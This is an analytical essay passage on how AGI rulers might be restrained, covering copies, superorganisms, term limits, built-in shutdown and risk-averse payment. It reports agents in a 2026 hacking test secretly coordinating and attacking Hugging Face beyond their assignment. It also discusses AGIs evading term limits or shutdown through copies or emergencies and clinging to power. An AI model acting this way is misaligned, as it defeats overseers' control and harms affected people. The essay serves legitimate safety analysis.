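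People often withhold sympathy from others even though they can recognise them as people. Fiske (2009), in *From Dehumanization and Objectification, to Rehumanization*, argues that people must first see someone as human, with a mind, before they can empathise. Her brain-imaging research suggests that they see members of groups they look down on, such as homeless people, this way less readily. Byrnes adds that sympathy gives people a motive to avoid it, because another's suffering is unpleasant to think about. They may turn their attention elsewhere, decide that the sufferer is an enemy or unimportant, or persuade themselves that he is all right.

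Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) produced this kind of avoidance in a laboratory. Players could choose $6 for themselves instead of $5. When they knew that taking the extra dollar would cut another player's payment from $5 to $1, about three-quarters refused it. When the other player's payment was hidden but they could click to reveal it for free, 44 per cent did not look.

Strong concern can overcome the urge to look away. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Batson argues that empathic concern leads people to help others for the others' sake. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 1981, students watched a young woman who appeared to be receiving electric shocks. Most of those who believed she was similar to them offered to take her place, even when they could easily have left. Few of the others offered when leaving was easy.

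An AGI might find it very easy to avoid seeing its subjects' suffering. A king sometimes has to ride past his beggars, but an AGI could govern a province through tables of figures, without seeing a face or hearing a voice. If it thought a thousand times faster than people, a cry for help lasting one second would seem to take more than a quarter of an hour. It would also have little in common with its subjects that could make it feel they were similar to it.

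Programmers could try to supply the missing responses. Byrnes expects that ordinary machine learning could detect human faces and speech. He would tune an AGI to care about people in particular, and it would protect animals as much as people wanted it to. Experience might strengthen the AGI's care for people. USC Dornsife describes an experiment in which people received rewards when a particular person was happy, and came to care more about that person's feelings even after the rewards had stopped. But *Social drives 1* says that desires fade once they no longer predict reward, and a short experiment cannot show whether the participants' concern would have lasted for years.

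The circle also determines whose approval the AGI would want. A social-instinct AGI might recognise that people have feelings and still not care what they thought of it, just as a teenager may not care what their parents think of their clothes. If other AGIs understood its work and could talk at its speed, it might come to admire them instead. It would then take pride in whatever they admired, and the good opinion of its human subjects would do little to restrain it.

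## Copying: a ruler that can staff its own government

The other AGIs around an AGI ruler might all be its copies. A human ruler has to put other people in charge of the army, the treasury and the police, and can never be sure what they want. An AGI could fill each post with a copy that started with the same memories and motives. No human has been able to do this, so the history of rulers offers no direct evidence of how such a government would behave, though it does show the problem that copying would solve.

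### Able deputies and loyal ones

A dictator often has most reason to fear his most capable minister. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue that an able minister is better at judging which plots against the dictator will work. Suppose plotters need the minister's help, and three in ten plots would succeed with it. The minister gains 10 by joining a plot that succeeds and loses 10 by joining one that fails. A minister who can't tell which plots will succeed would lose 4 on average by joining a plot (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4), so he stays loyal. A minister who can tell joins the three that will succeed and reports the other seven. The dictator is therefore safer with a less able minister, though that minister will run the country worse.

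The political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits Egorov and Sonin with the first model of this trade-off in autocracies. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the pair calls it a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts. In later work, Egorov and Sonin argue that the problem can reinforce itself. Repression makes a ruler less likely to fall but gives him more to lose if he does, so he cares even more about loyalty and less about competence. Eventually nobody who knows better can stop a disastrous decision, such as Mao's Great Leap Forward.

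A copy of the ruler would be as able as the ruler. If it also wanted the same things for the country, it would have no reason to join a plot, so the ruler would not have to choose between ability and loyalty when appointing officials. But a copy might be no better than a fool at preventing disasters, because it would tend to make the same mistakes as the ruler. Mao's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, lost his post for criticising the Great Leap Forward in 1959, whereas a copy of Mao might have seen nothing to criticise.

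### A company run by one mind

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. The human Pichai cannot personally supervise 200,000 employees, but copies of the AI could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, check every change to its software and handle every negotiation, while a central copy gathered what the others had learned. Patel expects such a company to have no principal-agent problem, which arises when someone acting on another's behalf has different aims.

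He expects it to get worse between the company and its shareholders, because the copies would know everything about the business and the shareholders would know as little as they do now. Under a government of copies, citizens would be in the same position as those shareholders. Citizens now learn about much official misconduct because officials fall out with one another or leak documents, and copies might do neither.

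Patel also discusses an argument by the essayist Gwern Branwen that an organisation's internal plans need an outside test, which for a company is profit and loss. A ruler without rivals would have no such test. If its copies all misread the harvest figures in the same way, it might not discover the error until people went hungry.

Patel gives only a 25 per cent chance that his essay roughly describes how such companies will work. He is also writing about the descendants of language models and says he does not mean emulations of existing people. An emulated chief executive's copies might develop plans that differ from his.

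### Superorganisms

Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, considered emulated people fifteen years before Patel, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for aims they share. The closest natural comparison is a colony of ants or bees.

Shulman starts from the fact that people get much more done when rested than when tired or bored. An employer could save an emulation at its best moment, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output several times for jobs that take less than an hour. The employer could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would want to escape, but a member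 of a superorganism would consent.

Shulman expects competition to favour emulations that consent to deletion. Since copying is cheap, employers could keep adding workers until wages barely covered the cost of their computers. A group that was even slightly more productive could then outbid the others for computers, and emulations that refused deletion could no longer afford to run. A country could ban such deletion, but it might fall behind one that allowed it.

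The same indifference to deletion could make superorganisms dangerous in war. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy the enemy but lead to retaliation that killed 90 per cent of the attackers. Ordinary people would see this as a 90 per cent chance of dying. A superorganism could replace its lost members once it had built new computers, so it might regard the loss as no worse than its daily deletions.

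A ruler would value superorganisms mainly for their reliability. Before giving an emulation any power, the ruler could put copies of it through staged temptations and inspect their software for signs of disloyalty. The ruler could then staff the army, civil service and police with billions of copies of the version that passed, perhaps one for every other resident. Shulman points out that such a government could enforce a liberal constitution as easily as a permanent tyranny. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent programs in general, which would include a social-instinct AGI.

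### Hanson's reply and copy clans

Robin Hanson doubts that superorganisms would grow so large. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that the members of a team or firm tend to share values more closely than the people of a whole nation or the world. When the parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may change too, and the differences may be hard to find and correct. Agents who share values can also coordinate badly, as when two generals who both want to save a city send their troops down the same road.

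Hanson also sees drawbacks to relying on a single mind. If a ruler uses only brief copies of one emulation, each copy can improve at its job only as much as a short run allows. If the copies stay in their jobs and learn, it may be impossible to merge what they have learned back into one mind. He adds that evolution has long favored people who fit into loyal teams, so making them even more loyal would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility.

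Hanson thinks property rights and contracts could provide most of the same benefits more easily. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to keep running. This requires far less devotion than a superorganism does. In his earlier essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson expected cheap copying to favour uploads that valued life even when it was hard or short. Such an upload might accept a brief life because it enjoyed living, without caring much about the group.

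Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society in which most emulations are copies of a small number of very productive people. All the copies of one person form a clan, whose members trust one another more than relatives usually do. The clan can advise its members and protect its shared reputation. But members do different work and have their own careers, so a clan is more like an unusually close family than a single mind. A government staffed by one clan would probably have fewer traitors than a human government, but it would still have political disputes.

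Whether Shulman or Hanson is right may depend on the job. Hanson's evidence comes from organisations whose members live and learn for years. It counts for less against copies that exist for an hour, because they have little time to acquire new values. A tax office might be able to use such copies to check returns. An ambassador who has spent a decade getting to know a foreign court has had time to acquire new values, and is harder to replace with a fresh copy.

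### Why copies of a person might compete

Copies with identical desires can still be enemies if they want something only one of them can have. In 1788, the philosopher Immanuel Kant recalled a remark attributed to King Francis I of France, who said that he and his fellow monarch Charles V wanted the same thing, Milan. The two fought several wars over it. Two copies of an ambitious politician would similarly each want to be president. If the politician wanted only for somebody to feed the poor, either copy could do it and the other would be content.

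People usually have both kinds of desire. A whole brain emulation and its copies would all remember having the same house, reputation and perhaps wife. A copy of an emulated ruler might be given a minor job, such as inspecting sewers, even though it remembered commanding the country that morning. Because the deputy would be a copy of itself, the ruler would know better than any human king how ambitious its deputy was, and this might alarm it. The deputy would also be as able as the ruler, and so better than an incompetent deputy at judging when a coup would succeed.

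Copies of a social-instinct AGI would have no human past to dispute, but Approval Reward could make each copy want the credit for itself. The rivalry people feel towards close friends might be even sharper between copies, because they would care about all the same things.

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) connects this problem with earlier work by Mancur Olson, the economist who also developed the stationary bandit theory. Olson showed in 1965 that large groups of selfish people often fail to achieve goals they all share. Suppose that one of 1,000 copies can do an extra hour's work that reduces its own welfare by 1 unit and gives the group 10 units of benefit. If the group divides the benefit equally, the copy gets back only 0.01 units. Copies that care mainly about themselves will therefore each leave the work to the others. Sotala warns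 that uploads may likewise cooperate no better than people do now. If so, being easy to copy could be a disadvantage to them, because they might flood the market with labour and end up poor.

Copies would also become different from one another. The one that commanded the army would hear from soldiers all day, and the one that ran the hospitals would hear from doctors. At the speeds Byrnes considers possible, each could have decades of separate experience within weeks, and they might then disagree about the budget as much as any two human ministers do.

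Identical twins are the nearest human comparison to copies of an AGI. Segal and Hershberger (1999) had pairs of twins play a game in which each player could gain by betraying the other, and found that identical twins cooperated more often than fraternal twins. This is weak evidence that copies would cooperate with each other, because twins usually grow up together, they don't remember having been the same person, and the stakes in the game were much lower than control of a country.

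If the copies did turn against each other, an AGI ruler would be in much the same position as the dictators Svolik describes, whose allies could remove them and who had no higher authority to enforce a bargain with those allies. Human subjects might benefit, since rival copies could need their support and offer something in return. But the subjects might also be caught in a civil war between equally capable commanders who could each predict what the other would do.

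### Making copies more loyal

The simplest remedy is to choose the right person to copy. Some people think that surviving means having their memories and character continue, in whatever body. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers thought or leaned towards thinking that a traveller would survive a machine that destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the traveller would die. An emulation that thought it would survive in this way might regard its deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, as long as another copy had been running since the day before. Someone else might think deletion was death but accept it for a cause, as some soldiers do.

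Choosing such people might make an emulation unusual, but it would not make it less human. But an opinion about personal identity may be harder to hold just before deletion than in a philosophy discussion, so an emulation that gave the survey's reassuring answer might still panic later at the thought of shutdown.

Shulman also suggests that an emulation could make its copies more loyal to one another. Suppose Alice plans to make two copies of herself and cares equally about both. If the copies care only about themselves, each may harm the other, so Alice has a reason to make them care about each other beforehand. Even a selfish person might therefore choose to make her successors less selfish, either by persuasion or by altering the software. Persuasion would leave the copies about as human as members of a religious order. If the alterations removed a copy's special concern for itself, the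 copy would be less like a human than social-instinct AGI is in most descriptions.

Another proposal is to end each copy before it can change, using resets like those an institution might use to preserve its founder's values. The copy would have the same drives but be in an extremely unusual situation. An official who existed for only an hour could not enjoy a bribe for long, but would also have little reason to worry about disgrace. The ruler would still need to run continuously to learn from experience, and would then become less like its officials.

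Sotala considers minds with no self-interest, which could share one goal and would not need police to cooperate. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that designers might make AI systems pursue a goal single-mindedly, whereas most people also want things such as status, sex and their own survival. Removing self-interest would be the most reliable remedy if it worked. It would also remove much of the reason for comparing the AGI with a human ruler, because many of the corrupting pressures in human politics come from what rulers want for themselves.

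Sotala and Patel also discuss joining minds or merging what they have learned, which could stop copies from growing apart. No person has absorbed a colleague's memories, so we can learn little from human experience about how this would affect character. Hanson's contracts would change the copies least, but somebody would have to enforce them, and if the enforcers were also copies, the ruler would already need to trust them.

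### Three hundred officials and one conscience

Copies that agreed with one another could weaken the protection that a government's many hands provide. Suppose a ruler orders 300 officials to help with a massacre, and each has a probability *p* of refusing. If *n* officials decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 0.01 and *n* at 300, the chance that at least one official refuses is about 95 per cent. If the officials are copies that all decide alike, that chance stays at 1 per cent. The average number of refusals is three in both cases. The human government will usually have a few dissenters, while the 300 copies will all comply 99 times in 100 and all refuse the remaining time.

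One refusal seldom stops a massacre, since the ruler can replace the official, but it can warn the victims or encourage others to refuse. Real officials influence one another, so their decisions are not fully independent. If there were an even chance that all 300 would follow the same lead, and they otherwise decided independently, the chance of at least one refusal would fall to about 48 per cent, which is still far higher than for the copies.

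The copies' 1 per cent may be too high if they are copies of the ruler. The ruler has already decided that the order is right, and its officials would begin with the same values and much of the same information. A copy might change its mind when it saw the victims, whom the ruler had not seen. This would happen less often the more alike the copies remained.

Copies of an AGI would share a good conscience as well as a bad one. Suppose each official has a 99 per cent chance of refusing a criminal order, and a single willing official can carry it out, for instance by releasing a deadly virus. If there are 300 independent officials, the chance that at least one will obey is 95 per cent. If they are copies that all decide alike, the chance is 1 per cent. Copying is therefore most dangerous for crimes that need many participants, and could give some protection against crimes that need only one.

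Copies of a good ruler could also prevent much everyday wrongdoing. An honest king may have tax collectors who steal, and he may never find out. An honest AGI could have copies of itself collect the taxes. Every village would then have honest officials for as long as the AGI and its copies stayed honest.

An enemy with a stolen backup could search it for threats and lies that worked, and for ways round its conscience. Suppose the copy refuses 99 per cent of the possible wordings of a criminal order, and that its answers to different wordings are independent. Someone who tried 300 wordings, restarting the copy each time, would have a 95 per cent chance of finding one that it accepted. The same wording might then work on every copy in the government. A human official would remember the earlier attempts and could warn his colleagues.

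### Coordination and dissent in July 2026

Hundreds of AI agents recently went along with a plan that no human had approved. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and intended to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the research nonprofit METR, reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

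The agents did much of their own organising. While one leading coordinator was active, it sent an estimated 10 per cent of all assignments, and other agents passed on parts of their work. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that came from this coordinator. Some agents took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes one agent that reasoned "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently let the others persuade it.

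Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their assignment, and nearly all of them joined anyway, according to Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, a Greek news report. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer, counts at least twenty agents that considered whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating. It found three that considered warning people, and says METR found no evidence that any agent tried to.

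These agents were not humanlike AGIs, and they were not all copies of one mind, since they ran on several different models. The 1,200 agents that joined the message board may not have been typical of the tens of thousands that OpenAI started. The 500 or so that stayed out of the attack did not necessarily object to it, since some may have stopped running before it began. Wijk and his co-authors may also have missed some dissent, because the record was so large that they had to analyse it with AI agents, which were often unreliable.

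Even so, if each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 1 per cent chance of trying to warn somebody, the chance that none would try is about six in a million. Either each agent's chance was much lower than 1 per cent, or the same influences kept most of them from trying.

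## Restoring limits by design

Human rulers are limited by ageing, a fragile body and the need for allies, none of which anyone designed. If an AGI lacked these limits, engineers could try to build substitutes, such as a date on which it stops running, a law that makes it hand over power, a dislike of risk, or a set of drives without the worst human ones. An AGI might be able to undo these substitutes, whereas a human ruler cannot abolish the natural limits.

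### A built-in death

Programmers could program an AGI to shut down permanently on a fixed date, after a certain number of tasks, or at a random moment. This would imitate old age, so if the AGI became a tyrant, its subjects could at least expect the tyranny to end.

Building the AGI to die at a random moment would avoid the last-minute looting that a known date encourages, but a short life could still make a selfish AGI a worse ruler. In the bandit's formula, restraint has a present value of 1/(*r* + *h*), while seizing everything is worth 8. Suppose that *r* is 0.03 and the built-in death is the only danger. If the AGI lives for 20 years on average, *h* is 0.05 and restraint is worth 12.5, so it waits. If it lives for 5 years on average, *h* is 0.2 and restraint is worth only 4.3, so it seizes everything. With these figures, restraint is worth more only if the AGI's average life is longer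 than about ten and a half years.

The AGI could escape the limit by deleting the instruction, building another AGI without one, or starting a copy of itself just before the end. An emulation that feared death would have a strong motive to try, and so might any AGI with unfinished work.

If an AGI can be harmed, a built-in death may also wrong it. Most people would condemn a scientist who altered an embryo so that the child would live for 40 years rather than 80. An AGI might lose far more, since its life might otherwise have had no fixed end. One reply draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. Some choices determine who will exist, and it is hard to see how such a choice harms a person who would not otherwise have existed. If the short-lived AGI is a different individual from the ageless one that designers could have made, the designers have not shortened anyone's life.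 The reply is weaker if programmers add the limit to a finished design, because they then seem to be giving the same AGI a shorter life.

Death might be good for the AGI. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl argued that people with endless time could put everything off forever, and the philosopher Bernard Williams thought that an endless life would eventually become unbearably dull. An emulation would probably procrastinate and get bored, though designers might be able to make an AGI that did neither. Boredom is a reason to let an AGI end its life when it chooses, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to set the date.

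A built-in death would therefore harm the AGI, mainly for people's benefit. Limiting it to AGIs in powerful posts would harm fewer of them, but those AGIs might resent the ageless ones around them. Removing a ruler from office and letting it live would offer much of the same protection and be easier to justify morally.

### Term limits and who enforces them

A term limit ends a ruler's time in office, as death would, but leaves him alive. It is meant to stop a president from filling the courts and agencies with loyal appointees until the whole government serves him. It can also make an autocracy more stable, because ambitious politicians who expect the top job to fall vacant have less reason to plot against the ruler. Term limits for a ruling AGI might likewise give rival AGIs a reason to wait.

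*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) traces how 234 incumbents in 106 countries responded to their term limits from 2000 onwards. About a third of those who reached their limit tried to stay in power. Outside the strongest democracies, about half did. Roughly a third of the attempts failed, so about two in nine of the presidents who reached their limit evaded it.

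None of them simply ignored the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because a term limit is unusually clear, since anyone can tell when a president's time is up. China's government routinely violates the constitution's guarantee of free speech without amending it. But when Xi Jinping decided to serve for more than ten years, he and his allies had the constitution changed first.

Presidents used five main strategies, and an AGI could adapt all of them.

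| Strategy | How it went for presidents | What an AGI might do |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40% of attempts failed | Persuade the public to drop the limit |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | Succeeded every time | Claim that its upgraded version is a new ruler |
| Ask the courts to reinterpret the limit | Failed only once | Appoint AI judges that share its motives |
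| Install a successor whom the president can control | Two-thirds of attempts failed | Hand over to a copy |
| Delay elections | About two-thirds of attempts succeeded | Declare an emergency |

Controlling a successor was one of the hardest strategies for presidents but might be one of the easiest for an AGI. Vladimir Putin managed it when Dmitry Medvedev held the Russian presidency for him, but most successors have ambitions of their own. A copy of an AGI might also refuse to take orders, but at first it would want much the same things as the original. A term limit for AGIs would therefore have to exclude copies of the last ruler and closely related AGIs, and somebody would have to judge which ones were too similar. The rule would then lack the clarity that makes a human term limit hard to ignore.

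Courts rarely enforced the limits. Versteeg and colleagues found that only Colombia's Constitutional Court had stopped an attempt, when it blocked a third term for Álvaro Uribe. Niger's court tried and failed. In 30 per cent of the successful attempts, courts helped the president stay. Most failed attempts met widespread popular resistance, as in Burkina Faso, where protesters burned down the parliament's chambers. Protesters can stop a president who needs the public's cooperation, but an AGI that ruled through machines might ignore them.

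The study cannot show why most presidents left on time. Some may have expected resistance if they stayed, and others may have thought they ought to go. An AGI that nobody could remove would leave only if it thought it ought to.

A milder limit might be easier to enforce. *Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau, 2020) argues that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to accept a temporary ban from office than a permanent one, because they can hope to return. Their absence also gives other politicians time to grow stronger. An AGI might similarly agree to a few years in storage if it trusted people to restart it. But if it could still do everything a government needed when it came back, its rivals might have gained little while it was away.

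### An AGI that prefers a safe share

The risk of being killed keeps many people from trying to seize power. An AGI that people would otherwise shut down or alter might have little to lose by trying. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), MacAskill and the philosopher Elliott Thornley propose giving such a system something to lose. Developers would pay AI systems for their work and train them to value each extra dollar less than the one before. A system trained this way would choose a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100.

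MacAskill and Thornley would like the value that a system places on having *w* dollars to be roughly

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*).

This value rises quickly at first but never exceeds 1, so owning the universe is worth barely more to the AGI than owning $1,000. Suppose a rebellion has an even chance of success and would leave the AGI with nothing if it failed. Rebelling is then worth 0.5. Suppose the AGI also sees a 51 per cent chance that people would keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. A promise of $394 is then worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)), just over 0.5, so it cooperates. An AGI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe to cooperate, even if it were certain of being paid.

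More risk aversion would not always be better. A much more risk-averse AGI might choose a 99 per cent chance of getting away with stealing $10 over a 51 per cent chance of earning $394.

The scheme works only if the AGI thinks payment is more likely than victory. If it expected a 99 per cent chance of winning and a 95 per cent chance of being paid, no sum would be enough. MacAskill and Thornley accept that they could not buy off an AI that was almost certain to win. They hope to make deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could reveal that their own goals had gone wrong or help make later systems safe.

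Byrnes is sceptical, and argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that being averse to risk is very different from being nice. A ruthless AGI that feared getting caught would wait until it had a really good plan. When a reader recommended the payment scheme in the comments, Byrnes imagined an AGI running 100 copies of itself on 100 servers, each with its own secret source of income. Such an AGI would have no particular reason to care about being promised another $500, because it could take what it wanted without risk.

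The reader replied that an AGI with these preferences makes the same choices however rich it is. This is true of the formula, because wealth that the AGI is sure to keep lowers the value of every further gain in the same proportion. But the point about risk remains, since an AGI that can safely take $500 has no need to earn it. Byrnes also saw a difficulty for people who wanted the AGI's advice. If they approved only plans they understood, the AGI would have a reason to offer plans that sounded good, and if they approved everything, it could free itself without rebelling.

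A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that risk-averse systems would give no warning, because they would rebel only once nobody could stop them. The reply was that a system accepting payment to reveal its true goals would give that warning without doing any damage.

Training may also not have the intended effect. Developers can offer an AI real bets of $1,000, but they cannot safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. MacAskill and Thornley report early experiments in which language models that had learned caution at low stakes were also fairly cautious at astronomically high stakes, though not consistently. In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of the two said he was unsure whether developers could make superintelligent systems reliably risk-averse.

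The same caution that discourages an AGI from launching a coup could make an AGI that already rules cling to power. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure of keeping power if it stays, and 95 per cent sure that people will honour a promise of a comfortable retirement. Retirement is then the riskier choice, and the AGI will refuse it however comfortable it is. Dictators also cling to office when they doubt that exile will be safe.

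Combining caution with kindness might be dangerous too. MacAskill and Thornley describe a risk-averse AI that cares only about human welfare. It might reject a policy that would almost certainly improve people's lives if the policy slightly raised the risk of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out that risk. They therefore recommend that rules, laws and human instructions constrain an AI's concern for human welfare. A social-instinct AGI with a strong Sympathy Reward might come close to this combination, and if it ruled, it might not have to obey anyone's instructions.

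### Which drives to leave out

Designers could also try to build an AGI without some of the motives that make human rulers cruel. Byrnes suggests that programmers could set his proposed circuit for sympathy and approval to treat everyone as a friend. The AGI would then never enjoy anyone's suffering or pick a fight for pleasure. It could still stop a bully, because it would care about the bully's victims.

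Byrnes suspects that a separate circuit makes people want others to fear them, and sees no use for it in an AGI. If he is right, designers could leave the circuit out, and a secure ruler would have one less reason to humiliate harmless people. An emulation would be harder to edit, because switching off its spite would not remove the decades of grudges and habits that had grown out of it.

Leaving out an emotion might also weaken sympathy. If people sympathise partly by faintly sharing what others feel, as Byrnes thinks, an AGI that could not feel spite might have trouble recognising it in others, and so might fail to see why two villages wanted to harm each other even if they also hurt themselves. Byrnes suggests that designers might have to include spite at a very low strength, or only during training, unless they could find another way for the AGI to detect emotions.

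A reader of Byrnes's post doubted that friendly drives could be separated from hostile ones, and expected the same processes to produce both. Byrnes suspects that different groups of neurons handle the two, even if they work in similar ways, but neither he nor the reader has direct evidence.

Status-seeking would probably be harder to remove than spite, because it comes from the same Approval Reward as pride in being honest. If designers weakened the whole drive, the AGI would crave less admiration but might also take less pride in its virtues. It would also be less restrained from pursuing other people's pleasure against their wishes. Byrnes adds that wanting the approval of real people can encourage flattery and brainwashing as well as respect for democratic fairness. He would keep some of this desire but has not worked out how much.

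### Whether an AGI would remove its limits

An AGI powerful enough to need a limit might also be able to remove it. This objection is strongest against limits the AGI sees as obstacles. If it wants to go on ruling, it will look for a way around a shutdown date or a term limit, and it will usually be more capable than the people who set the limit.

But an AGI that can remove a limit does not necessarily have a reason to. Suppose a man who loves his children could take a pill that would make him indifferent to them and leave him free to enjoy himself. He would refuse, because he judges the pill by his current desires, which include wanting his children to be safe. For the same reason, an AGI that cared about its subjects would refuse to remove that care, even if it expected to rule more comfortably afterwards.

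The reply is weaker for motives that the agent does not endorse. A smoker who wants to quit would gladly take a pill that ended his craving, and people can likewise see their caution as timidity that they would like to lose. MacAskill and Thornley argue that a risk-averse AI would have no obvious reason to abandon its preferences, because they are consistent. Nobody could exploit it with a series of trades that it would accept one by one but that would leave it worse off overall. But an AGI with human dispositions might have reasons other than inconsistency to change its preferences. If it admired bold leaders, it could be ashamed of its caution and remove it.

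Designers would therefore do better to make an AGI proud of respecting its limits. George Washington gave up the American presidency after two terms in 1797, though no law required him to, and his successors treated his example as a custom. The custom lasted for more than a century, until Franklin Roosevelt, a popular president, was willing to break it in a crisis and won a third term in 1940. The country later added a term limit to its constitution.

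An AGI that protected its own motives would also protect any mistakes in them. If its designers had accidentally made it proud of never admitting an error, it might defend that trait as firmly as its honesty. One reader of Byrnes's post would like an AGI to predict where changes to itself would lead, so that it could reject a change that would end in torture. The reader would not want it to reject a change merely because it would lose a preference it had acquired by chance. The reader thought this would require a decent starting point and some willingness to defer to people.

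Even a sincere motive might cover less than its designers intended. An AGI could take pride in leaving office on time and still see nothing wrong with choosing a copy of itself as its successor. To prevent this, designers would have to make it care about the purpose of the limit, which is to let people with other aims take over. That purpose is harder to specify than a date, and nobody could fully test whether the AGI cared about it until the AGI had real power to give up.

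### When a limit would remove a good ruler

A limit that removes bad rulers from power will also remove good ones. Opponents of presidential term limits similarly complain that voters may have to give up the leader they prefer. The loss could be much greater with an AGI. Byrnes expects a competent AGI could permanently prevent anyone from creating an AI that would destroy humanity. He hopes an AGI that took control to do this would be benevolent, or would eventually yield power to some better process. If that AGI were designed to die, its protection might end before anything could replace it.

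People could instead limit a ruler's time in office and make a few rules permanent, such as a ban on torture. A bad successor could then do less harm because it could not repeal those rules, though the permanent rules would carry the usual dangers of fixing values permanently.

A term limit that only good rulers obey could be worse than none. Suppose 100 countries each have an AGI ruler, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad. When their terms end, all the good rulers leave, but 15 of the bad ones find a way to stay. If one in five of the 85 new rulers is bad, there will be 17 new bad rulers and 32 in all. If the same proportions held at the end of every term, about half the countries would eventually have bad rulers. With no limit, the figure would stay at 20, though the same 20 countries would suffer throughout. If people could enforce the limit on everyone, there would still be about 20 bad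 rulers at any time, but none would last longer than one term.

This result depends on people being no better at choosing the second ruler than the first. If they learned from experience, so that only one new ruler in twenty was bad, the number of bad rulers would settle at about 17, even if most bad rulers still evaded the limit.
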